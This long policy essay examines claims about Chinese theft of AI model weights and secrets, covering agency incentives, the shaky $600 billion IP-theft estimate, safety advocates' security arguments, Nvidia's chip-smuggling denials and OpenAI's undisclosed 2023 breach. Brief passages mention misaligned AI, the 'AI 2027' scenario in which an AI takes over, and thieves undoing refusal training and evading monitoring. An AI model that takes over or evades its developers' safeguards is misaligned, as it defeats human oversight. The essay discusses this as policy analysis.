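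The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). By May 2026, the center had agreements to test unreleased models from every major American frontier developer and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The June order then gave the main decision to the NSA and only a consulting role to the center's parent institute.

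The center has since added "Super Intelligence" to its name, lost another director and stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Some observers think this could bring the center more money and influence, while critics fear that officials could alter or suppress its findings. For now, the civilian center has lost influence to an agency that keeps its results classified.

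MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has more openly tied its growth to the Chinese threat. In July 2022 its director general, Ken McCallum, said MI5 had more than doubled its effort against Chinese activity and planned to expand it as much again. It was running seven times as many investigations as in 2018. The following year MI5 gained a new arm, the National Protective Security Authority, which advises businesses and universities on protecting their research. The warning and the expansion came together, but we would also expect that if Chinese espionage had increased. Britain publishes only a combined budget for its three main intelligence agencies, so outsiders can't see how much MI5 spends on China.

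### Why a missed theft costs more than a false alarm

An agency can have reason to warn too often even if nobody in it wants a larger budget. Suppose its analysts put the probability that Chinese hackers are inside a developer's network at *p*. If the agency stays silent and a theft follows, it suffers a penalty *M* in blame. If it warns and there was no intruder, it suffers a smaller penalty *F*. The agency does better by warning when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

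If an agency gets nine times as much blame for missing a threat as for raising a false alarm, it will warn whenever the probability that a threat is real is above 10 percent. About nine in ten of its warnings near that threshold will be wrong, even if its analysts are honest about every one.

A low threshold can be sensible, which is why people accept smoke alarms that go off when they make toast. But much of the harm from an agency's false alarms falls on other people, such as companies that may lose customers and researchers who may lose their jobs. If a miss did only three times as much total harm as a false alarm, the right threshold would be 25 percent, and warnings given at probabilities between 10 and 25 percent would do more harm than good.

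In 2015, blame fell very unevenly between failing to stop a theft and wrongly alleging one. That July, the head of the Office of Personnel Management resigned after hackers, whom US officials linked to China, stole the records of more than 21 million people. In September, prosecutors dropped their case against Xiaoxing Xi, a Temple University physicist whom FBI agents had arrested at gunpoint. The prosecutors had accused him of sending China the design of a protected device, but experts said the drawings showed something else. Xi and his family suffered most of the harm from that mistake.

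This model explains only warnings that carry little risk for the agency. A public accusation that names a company or a government can damage diplomacy, expose a source or fail in court, so *F* may be much higher.

### Where the $600 billion figure comes from

Officials and commentators often say that intellectual property theft costs the United States up to $600 billion a year. The number comes from a private body, the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, whose co-chairs were Dennis Blair, a former director of national intelligence, and Jon Huntsman, a former ambassador to China. In its 2017 update, the IP Commission (2017) added three estimates:

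| Type of loss | Low estimate | High estimate | How the commission got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | Assumed that 20 percent of counterfeits replaced a real sale |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1 percent of US GDP |
| Trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1 to 3 percent of US GDP |

The totals are $227 billion and $599 billion. Trade secrets make up 90 percent of the higher total, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the 1 to 3 percent range.

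The commission took that range from a 2014 study by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and CREATe.org, a nonprofit that works to protect intellectual property. Passman (2014), who led CREATe.org, told a Senate subcommittee that they had used fraud, corruption, copyright theft and black markets as proxies. They did not count thefts, but reasoned, in effect, that trade secret theft probably costs about as much as other crimes that are hard to measure.

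*Trade Secrets*, part of a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, takes this method apart. The 2014 study listed eight proxies but settled on a range that fit only four of them. Apart from being illegal, drug trafficking and tax evasion have little in common with stealing a chip design. American spending on research and development is about 2.5 percent of GDP, so at the top of the range thieves would take more each year than the country spends on research. (The 2014 study argued that secrets are worth more than the research behind them.)

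The Canadian paper proposes a different proxy, the share of inventory that shops lose to theft. It applies that share, 1.62 percent, to the $129 billion that foreigners paid to use American intellectual property in 2019, which gives about $2 billion a year. This is probably too low, because companies don't license the secrets they most want to keep, and those are the ones a spy would look for. It also covers only theft across borders. Still, the commission's lowest figure for trade secrets is about 90 times as large, so neither method gives a reliable estimate of the loss.

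The commission had some official support from William Evanina, the government's senior counterintelligence official, who had said in 2015 that economic espionage by hacking cost $400 billion a year. The commission wrote that it had found no evidence casting doubt on his figure, but this is a weak test because nobody could easily check it.

The estimate grew more alarming as people repeated it. The headline of the IP Commission's 2017 press release, *Up to $600 Billion Dollars in American Intellectual Property Stolen Annually*, gave only the upper figure. The FBI repeated the full range in a 2019 brochure for businesses, but the brochure was about China and the estimate covered the whole world. In 2025 an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, credited the FBI with an estimate that Chinese theft and corporate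 espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. The article omitted the lower figure and did not say that the estimate included counterfeit goods and countries other than China.

The article used the $600 billion estimate to argue that federal agencies should do more to protect AI developers. That argument may be sound, but the estimate doesn't support it. The figure is based on data from about 2015 and doesn't measure stolen AI.

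### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Agencies often have good reasons to keep evidence secret. A former official quoted by DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, warned that careless declassification could ruin hacking tools, damage relations with foreign partners and get people killed. But secrecy also hides mistakes, and the claims of the agencies that know most about Chinese espionage are the hardest to check.

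The dispute over distillation involves two kinds of evidence. Evidence of what happened on the developers' services is mostly in their own logs. The developers could show samples to independent researchers without exposing an intelligence source, although they would have to protect customers' data and hide some of their detection methods. Evidence of whether the Chinese government knew might come from an intercepted message or an informant, and intelligence agencies could lose that source if the evidence were published.

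In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Beijing was "likely" aware. On the intelligence agencies' standard scale, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the three agencies were using that scale, they saw at least a one in five chance that Beijing didn't know. They did not state how confident they were in this judgment or what kind of evidence supported it.

Readers can check a few details of the advisory, and some look careless. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025", but the list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. They also listed OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. That model is open-weight, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. These may be slips in dating and labeling, and they don't show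 that the campaigns never happened, but they make it harder to accept the classified part on trust.

The agencies have been just as secretive about testing. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework, the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to rely on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence is possible.

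Congressional committees and inspectors general can examine classified evidence for the public, but they can't always correct what the public hears. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the agencies had removed caveats from the version they published. The secret evidence was more doubtful than the public case, though outsiders had assumed it was stronger.

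### How far agencies restrain themselves

Defenders of the agencies reply that false alarms damage their credibility. The Iraq error did, and it led to stricter standards for expressing uncertainty. It didn't visibly reduce their funding. The published national intelligence budget rose from $43.5 billion in 2007 to $53.1 billion in 2010, though two wars account for much of that. Weak cases against academics also hurt the Justice Department. In 2022, after more than three years, it ended its China Initiative, a program against Chinese economic espionage, and the official in charge conceded that the program had created a perception of bias.

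Agencies sometimes hedge more than companies do. The three agencies claimed less about Beijing's role in distillation than Dario Amodei, who had written of state backing. They were less careful about how much distillation matters to the Chinese firms, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

Governments have also been slower than companies to accuse China. The security company Mandiant publicly identified a Chinese army hacking unit in February 2013, and US prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers fifteen months later. Congress then ordered a report listing the countries that did the most economic spying online. The IP Commission complained that the report arrived seventeen months late and without the list. The three agencies published their accusations about distillation about seven months after OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs.

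In November 2015, William Evanina, the US counterintelligence chief, said he had seen no sign that Chinese hacking of American companies had changed. But in June 2016, FireEye, which sold protection from hackers, reported that intrusions by Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014.

Agencies don't always control how the government describes a threat. In September 2025 British prosecutors dropped a case against two men accused of spying for China, which both denied. Prosecutors said the government had not supplied evidence that China was a threat to national security at the time of the alleged offenses. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said he was frustrated and that Chinese state actors threatened Britain's security every day.

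## Why do AI safety advocates use the theft argument?

AI safety advocates worry mainly that a powerful model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that it could be misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Many also warn that China will steal model weights, although most of their reasons for guarding the weights would apply even if China had no interest in them.

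### The argument from safety

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Future models will be capable of great harm.
2. Developers limit the harm by training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users and closing accounts.
3. A thief who has the weights can undo the training and avoid the monitoring.
4. A careful developer with a lead over its rivals can stop to fix a dangerous model. If a rival steals the model, the lead disappears and the developer has to hurry.
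5. Strong security takes years to build.

Developers should therefore secure their weights before they build dangerous models.

A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only the model's basic design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights, and computing power, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time.

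Losing the safeguards is dangerous whether the thief is a Chinese spy, a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee. But only a rival with many chips and engineers, most likely China, could use stolen weights to threaten the lead. A terrorist group could not compete with OpenAI because it would have no large data centers in which to train the next model. The safety argument is therefore a reason to guard against all thieves, and an additional reason to worry about China.

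The argument about the lead also assumes that whoever is ahead would use the extra time to be careful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the US government would. They write that the Trump administration seeks global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. Companies may behave differently. Anthropic held back its Mythos model, and holding a model back is easier when no competitor sells something similar.

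### What the main texts asked for

The field's vocabulary comes from RAND's report. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which kinds of attackers could use each. They also described five security levels, in which a developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, one at level 3 can stop criminal syndicates and its own disloyal staff, and one at level 5 can stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

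RAND defined the attackers by their skill and resources, not their nationality. Its evidence of what states can do includes China's hackers but also the 231 offensive operations that American spy agencies carried out in 2011. The report also mentions leaks of leading models from Meta and the French company Mistral, neither known to involve theft by a state. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, co-author Dan Lahav is chief executive of an AI security company, so he stood to gain if developers took the report's advice.

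Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, put China at the center of his case for tighter lab security. His June 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness" predicted AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, soon afterwards. In its chapter on theft, "Lock Down the Labs", he wrote that developers were handing the key secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". He wanted data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, with researchers working under constant monitoring in rooms built for classified material. He thought this would more or less require a government project.

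In the chapter, Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could spend an extra six months on making superintelligence safe if it had a lead of one or two years, but would have no time for safety if its lead were only one or two months.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American developers would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Chinese companies did learn to train reasoning models, one of the advances he had in mind. But DeepSeek published its method in January 2025, and nobody has shown that the company stole it. The prediction is hard to judge because outsiders can't easily tell whether the ideas leaked or Chinese engineers had them independently. To support his warning, Aschenbrenner reprinted Marc Andreessen's unsupported remark about "nightly downloads".

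Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP. It is said to manage more than $1.5 billion, Transformer reports, invested mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. The fund gains if companies build as much as he predicted, and his essay called for a trillion-dollar expansion. It has much less to gain from his security proposals, which would raise developers' costs and slow them down, so his financial interest is a better reason to question his claims about the race than to question those proposals.

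*AI 2027*, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents the argument as a story in which Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American model and the American lead shrinks to a few months. When researchers find signs that a later model is misaligned, the people in charge must decide whether to stop. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* describes the story's two endings. In "Slowdown", safety measures lead to a beneficial AI, while in "Race", fear of losing to China keeps the project going and the AI takes over. The story illustrates why people who fear misaligned AI care about the lead, though it isn't evidence about what China does.

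Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two of the most prominent advocates of spending more on AI to compete with China. They wanted governments to track chips and protect weights, mainly to keep powerful AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. To restrain rival powers, they relied on the threat that countries would sabotage each other's attempts to dominate through AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* also warned, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. It was published about six weeks after Wang told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war.

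### Why they name China

Politicians respond to China more readily than to misaligned AI. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, calls the contest with China "essentially the only effective contemporary strategy" for winning bipartisan support for government resources. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". But Werner and Sacks are both critics describing what other people do.

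Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who study global catastrophic risks, come closer to recommending the tactic. They argue that getting one government to act for its own security is an easier first step, "both logistically and rhetorically", than an international agreement. Precautions against China would also stop other thieves, and countries could later cooperate on whatever they couldn't solve alone. Their precedent is biological weapons, which states first gave up for national security reasons and then banned by treaty. That precedent is mixed, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program after signing. They also warn that if governments care more about beating a rival than about the dangers of AI, the same approach will block cooperation.

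Aschenbrenner seems to sincerely believe the theft argument. He has said that OpenAI fired him partly because he sent its board a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his departure. Werner also believes that AI is too powerful to let rivals take the lead, and calls securing model weights the most critical factor in keeping the American advantage. But Werner thinks talk of a race makes war more likely. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the policy could be worthwhile even if China never tried to steal anything.

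An AI safety advocate who values security against any thief has good reason to back a bill aimed at China, even without knowing anything about Chinese espionage. When such advocates join the warnings, they enlarge the coalition for better security but add no evidence for the theft claim. No prominent safety advocate has publicly admitted to warning of a Chinese threat they don't believe in.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

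Much of the research on AI security depended on one donor. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and one of its priorities is preventing global catastrophes. It launched CSET in 2019 with a $55 million grant and gave RAND more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biological risks. It also funds the Horizon Fellowship, which, according to Transformer, placed AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during the Biden presidency.

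The same people appear in several of these organizations. Jason Matheny was CSET's founding director, served on Schmidt's national commission, worked in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND. The 2024 RAND report thanks him and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who joined Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

RAND answers the charge of influence with a statement in the report that it checks the quality of its research, requires staff to disclose conflicts of interest, has policies to protect its intellectual independence, and discloses who pays for published work. The last promise is hard to reconcile with the report's funding note, which describes the source only as "gifts from RAND supporters".

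The report's quality checks are a better defense. One peer reviewer came from RAND itself and another from the Center for a New American Security. Reviewers can't remove a donor's influence over which questions researchers study, but anyone can compare RAND's list of attacks with the real cases in its appendix. Still, CSET, RAND and a former Horizon fellow in a Senate office are not three independent sources.

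### What the argument has achieved

The influence is clearest in company policies. In 2024 Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework, and Situational Awareness says the company matched the framework's security levels to RAND's. Aschenbrenner credited the company with admitting that it was still at the lowest level. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published policies that tied precautions to a model's dangers, and RAND wrote its levels partly to make such policies concrete, so RAND and the companies seem to have influenced each other.

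The top level is still a long way off. The SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry, wants American developers to have the option of adopting it within three years, one of its leaders said in *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI. The option would not oblige developers to adopt it.

Several laws also contain security requirements. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and the computers that hold them. A March 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice set RAND's security level 3 as a minimum. The final code instead asks companies to guard against insiders, non-state outsiders, and any other attackers they expect. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act took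 a similar approach.

These laws probably owe more to the safety argument than to fear of China. Officials in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany had been debating catastrophic risks in general, and none of these provisions is limited to foreign thieves. In Washington, where the China argument should work best, the government has mostly offered voluntary help. One of the few federal rules on weight security was in President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers of the largest models to report how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. David Sacks, an administration official, defended the decision by saying that the order had hamstrung American companies while China's DeepSeek was catching up.

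This counts against Werner's claim that nothing else works, at least outside Washington. It doesn't prove that advocates would do better without mentioning China, because the safety argument hasn't persuaded Congress to require security either.

### Is there a race to lose?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known objection from within the field. In an article for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argue that China does not appear to be racing toward AGI. Most of its influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and its leaders have not made it a national target. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say the real race is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. Rendall and colleagues quote Ó hÉigeartaigh as saying elsewhere that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted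 by US-associated actors".

He also thinks that repeating the story could make it true. If American leaders keep saying that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the others, Chinese leaders may believe them. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a July 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that "Situational Awareness" helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe.

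There are some good replies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American rivals. A Chinese company could also steal a model for ordinary commercial reasons. And although American companies and officials have talked about an AI race since about 2017, this has not visibly made China race for general AI. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for the technology.

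The objection does expose a problem in Aschenbrenner's plan. He wrote that the "saving grace" was that Chinese leaders had probably not yet grasped the importance of AGI, so developers had time to improve their security before the full espionage effort began. But he wrote this in a widely read essay that explained why AGI would decide the balance of military power, and the essay itself could have alerted those leaders and shortened that time.

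Safety advocates also can't control how frightened officials respond. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for this recommendation "threadbare". A state program to speed up development conflicts with the aims of advocates who want developers to be able to slow down. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions behind such a race also show why it would be so dangerous. For example, if superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before anyone gets it.

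### The effect on cooperation and on safety research

Many safety researchers think the United States and China will eventually need to agree on limits. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo argues that the aggressive American approach is upending progress toward a global framework. Samm Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

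Defenders of weight security can answer that protecting model weights is one of the least hostile things a country can do. Chip controls are meant to slow China's own AI work, while securing data centers only stops China from taking someone else's. An agreement to pause would also achieve little if criminals could steal the models that both sides had set aside. But this answer works only for advocates who call for security without also describing AI as a race with China, and Aschenbrenner did both.

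Werner concludes that if China becomes determined to steal weights and nobody can stop it, Washington has less reason to race and more reason to negotiate. Rendall and colleagues note that some researchers expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. The independent writer Gwern Branwen doubts the value of a lead even without theft, asking in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* what good it does to reach AGI first and then "stand by while they catch up". Aschenbrenner answers that the United States could use its advantage to set up an international safety regime. That requires China to accept the terms or the United States to impose them, and he doesn't explain convincingly how either would happen without a war.

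Tight security would also hinder AI safety research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that security good enough to stop a state would slow safety research "a lot", along with work on capabilities. Researchers who need permission for every experiment will run fewer of them. Aschenbrenner replies that a 10 percent slowdown is better than losing everything to theft, and that building the defenses gradually would be less disruptive than a sudden crackdown. The first part of his reply depends on the 10 percent figure, which he used as an illustration and did not measure.

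### Secrecy toward the public

Helen Toner supports stronger security, but she told the Senate in April 2026 that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to hide risks. She listed information that companies could share without helping a competitor much, including the results of tests for dangerous abilities, the goals they train their models to follow, their reasons for thinking their precautions are adequate, and how far they already use AI to automate their own research. Very little of this overlaps with the architectures and training recipes that a thief would want.

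Some of this information could still help an attacker, such as by revealing which model is best at hacking. Toner suggested that companies publish some results, give sensitive ones to the government, and let an outside auditor inspect others on company premises. She also pointed out that spies can already break into the companies that store these secrets, so keeping a copy in a classified government system may not add much danger.

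Toner's advice conflicts with parts of Aschenbrenner's plan. He wanted the government to threaten leakers with prison and to limit employees' freedom to leave. She asked Congress to protect employees who report dangers to public safety. The law could do both if it clearly distinguished leaking a training method from giving a safety warning, but an employee who could go to prison for misjudging the difference would probably keep quiet.

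Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly agreed in 1940 not to publish his measurements on graphite. Those measurements could have corrected an error that led German scientists to choose a worse material for their reactor. Even if secrecy mattered as much as Aschenbrenner thinks, the example doesn't justify a company withholding evidence that its own model is dangerous. Fermi withheld a technical result that would have helped a rival build a bomb, and Toner would also keep that kind of secret.

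## Who gains from playing the Chinese threat down?

Many of the people who warn about Chinese theft gain when the public believes them, but other groups gain when the public is unconcerned. The richest of these is Nvidia, whose chips train and run most frontier models. Nvidia and its critics argue mostly about smuggling, which differs from theft because smugglers usually pay for the chips they send to China. But officials often make the two accusations together, as Michael Kratsios did against Moonshot in July 2026.

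### What Nvidia earns in China

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, companies based in mainland China and Hong Kong bought $25.0 billion of Nvidia's products, or 19 percent of its sales, according to the annual report table in edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. The next year they bought $19.7 billion, or 9 percent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. Those sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in revenue that quarter.

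Nvidia does very well without China, but it could earn more by selling there. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has estimated the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of a 2025 earnings call.

None of these figures measures what smuggling is worth to Nvidia. The company sells most of its chips to firms that build servers, many of them American or Taiwanese, so a chip that ends up in Beijing may appear in its accounts as a sale to Taiwan. Culper Research, a short seller that profits when Nvidia's share price falls, alleged in May 2026 that China accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue the year before. Nvidia may also gain less from smuggling than its critics assume. In late 2025 it was selling about as many chips as it could make, so other customers would probably have bought many of the smuggled ones.

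### What Nvidia said about smuggling

In spring 2025, Anthropic argued for stricter chip controls and mentioned smugglers who hid chips in prosthetic baby bumps. Nvidia accused the company of telling "tall tales" (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Chinese customs officers had in fact caught a woman wearing a fake baby bump in 2022, though it held ordinary computer processors, not AI chips.

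Two weeks later Huang said that Nvidia's hardware was too large to smuggle easily and that there was no evidence of anyone diverting its chips to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Sees No Evidence of AI Chip Diversion Into China* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion’* reports that he was discussing Grace Blackwell, the company's newest and bulkiest product, though he said "any AI chip".

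Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, compared such statements with the criminal cases in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Prosecutors had alleged one scheme to export $160 million of H100 and H200 chips and another to divert $510 million of servers. The second case, from March 2026, included charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Warren's letter also cites a Bloomberg interview from November 20, 2025, in which Huang again denied any diversion. That day, the Justice Department announced arrests over chips that had allegedly reached China through Malaysia and Thailand.

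Huang changed his position on December 3, 2026, when he told the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips, of diverting them to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The dates Huang gave make his earlier denials look worse. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia had become suspicious when Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Since suspicion isn't proof, Huang may have thought the matter unresolved. But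 by November 2025 his company had already found enough to drop a large customer, so his denial was careless at best.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the senators he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. This wording is careful, because many export rules depend on what a company knew. The Commerce Department warns that a company that ignores red flags may count as having known, which should discourage willful blindness. But a seller that investigates its customers thoroughly may lose both the sale and the ability to say it saw no evidence of diversion.

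Two days before the hearing, Huang answered questions from House members in private. Their committees counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). The transcript is more than 250 pages long, and the count alone doesn't show how often he should have been able to answer.

### The case for selling to China, and the money behind it

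Huang told the senators that America must win its competition with China, and argued that the country is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how he personally persuaded President Trump to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, by arguing that a China dependent on American chips is better for the United States than a China without them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same case more crudely, speaking of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

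Chinese officials seem to have agreed that dependence was a danger. After Lutnick's remark they told companies to avoid the H20, and more recently they have restricted imports of the better H200. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved them. The argument therefore has some force, but the policy may not work, because a government that recognizes the danger can refuse the chips.

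Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, led a $10 million lobbying push for chip sales and spoke with government officials several times a day, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*. *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) compares that sum with the company's disclosures. The disclosures name particular chip bills but, like other companies' lobbying reports, don't break spending down by subject, so they can't show how much went toward sales to China. Nvidia is also setting up a political action committee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*.

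Nvidia also gave $25 million toward Trump's White House ballroom a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales. Trump owns millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock, though the White House says that outside institutions manage his investments and that he has no conflict of interest. The donation may have helped, but Huang had also lobbied for months and Trump had just held a summit with Xi Jinping, so the timing doesn't show which of these mattered.

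### Influencers who favored chip sales

In November 2026 Model Republic published Philip Dowdell's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* The site belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against the conduct of large AI companies. Dowdell concluded that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to promote articles that mostly favored the AI industry. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns, which he attributed to the marketing firm Urban Legend. Some defended chip sales to China, and others attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke".

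Dowdell traced the links in the posts. A shortened link usually sent the reader first to an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the influencer and the campaign, and only then to the article. He had three reasons to connect that address with Urban Legend:

- Many of the final web addresses contained a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.
- In 2022 WIRED had identified another web domain that Urban Legend used, and links from that domain had passed through mycreator.studio too.
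- An archived copy of Urban Legend's software, from December 2023, contained terms under which it pays influencers for each click or sign-up that it tracks.

This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence that any particular influencer was paid for a particular post, which is presumably why Dowdell wrote "likely".

The links also don't show who the client was. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, including one for an unsigned article in Upward News that praised H200 sales. Urban Legend's first link to that article appeared within two and a half hours of publication. But a trade group, an investor or a political ally of the administration could have paid for the same posts. Urban Legend declined to comment, and it sometimes runs campaigns that contradict each other. One post in the network did name a sponsor, Build American AI, the group that had paid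 other influencers to warn about China.

### Companies that use Chinese models

A company that builds its product on a free Chinese model has a reason to hope that the US government finds nothing wrong with the model. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. If the government banned Qwen, Airbnb would have to pay more or rebuild the service.

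Other companies prefer not to bring up their use of Chinese models. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor released a model without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and acknowledged this after users noticed. Saying so at release might have lost it customers who worry about Chinese AI.

Companies that host models earn money from Chinese ones as well. Nvidia may soon join these hosts, because it has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). American sanctions would also hurt investors in Chinese AI companies, including American investors. Z.AI and MiniMax, two of the six firms that the US security agencies accused of distillation, sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York.

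### The intrusion that OpenAI kept quiet

Frontier developers gain from alarm about China when they ask for power plants or chip controls, but they can gain from silence about it when the subject is their own security. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that better defenses would cost a developer $200 million and lower the chance of a major theft by 10 percentage points. If the theft would cost the developer $1 billion, the defenses save it an expected $100 million, so it won't buy them. If the theft would also cost the rest of the country $5 billion, the total expected saving is $600 million, three times the cost of the defenses, but the developer gets only a sixth of that benefit while paying the full cost. Any company whose secrets matter to national security faces some version of this problem.

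OpenAI's handling of a 2023 break-in shows that a developer might also keep a theft to itself. Early that year, a hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board, which then included Helen Toner, but did not tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the break-in in July 2024.

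According to the Times, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They may well have been right. But deciding that the break-in was no threat to national security also spared the company embarrassment, and by not calling the FBI they gave up the help of the agency best placed to check. In May 2023, a month after telling his staff about the break-in, Sam Altman testified to the Senate about the risks of AI, and senators had no public way of knowing it had happened.

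The case does not directly support the theft claim, because nobody has connected the hacker to China. It still made some employees worry that if one person could get in, a state could too. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board made a similar complaint about Chinese spies. OpenAI told the Times that it had dealt with the incident before he joined and that it disagreed with his description of its security.

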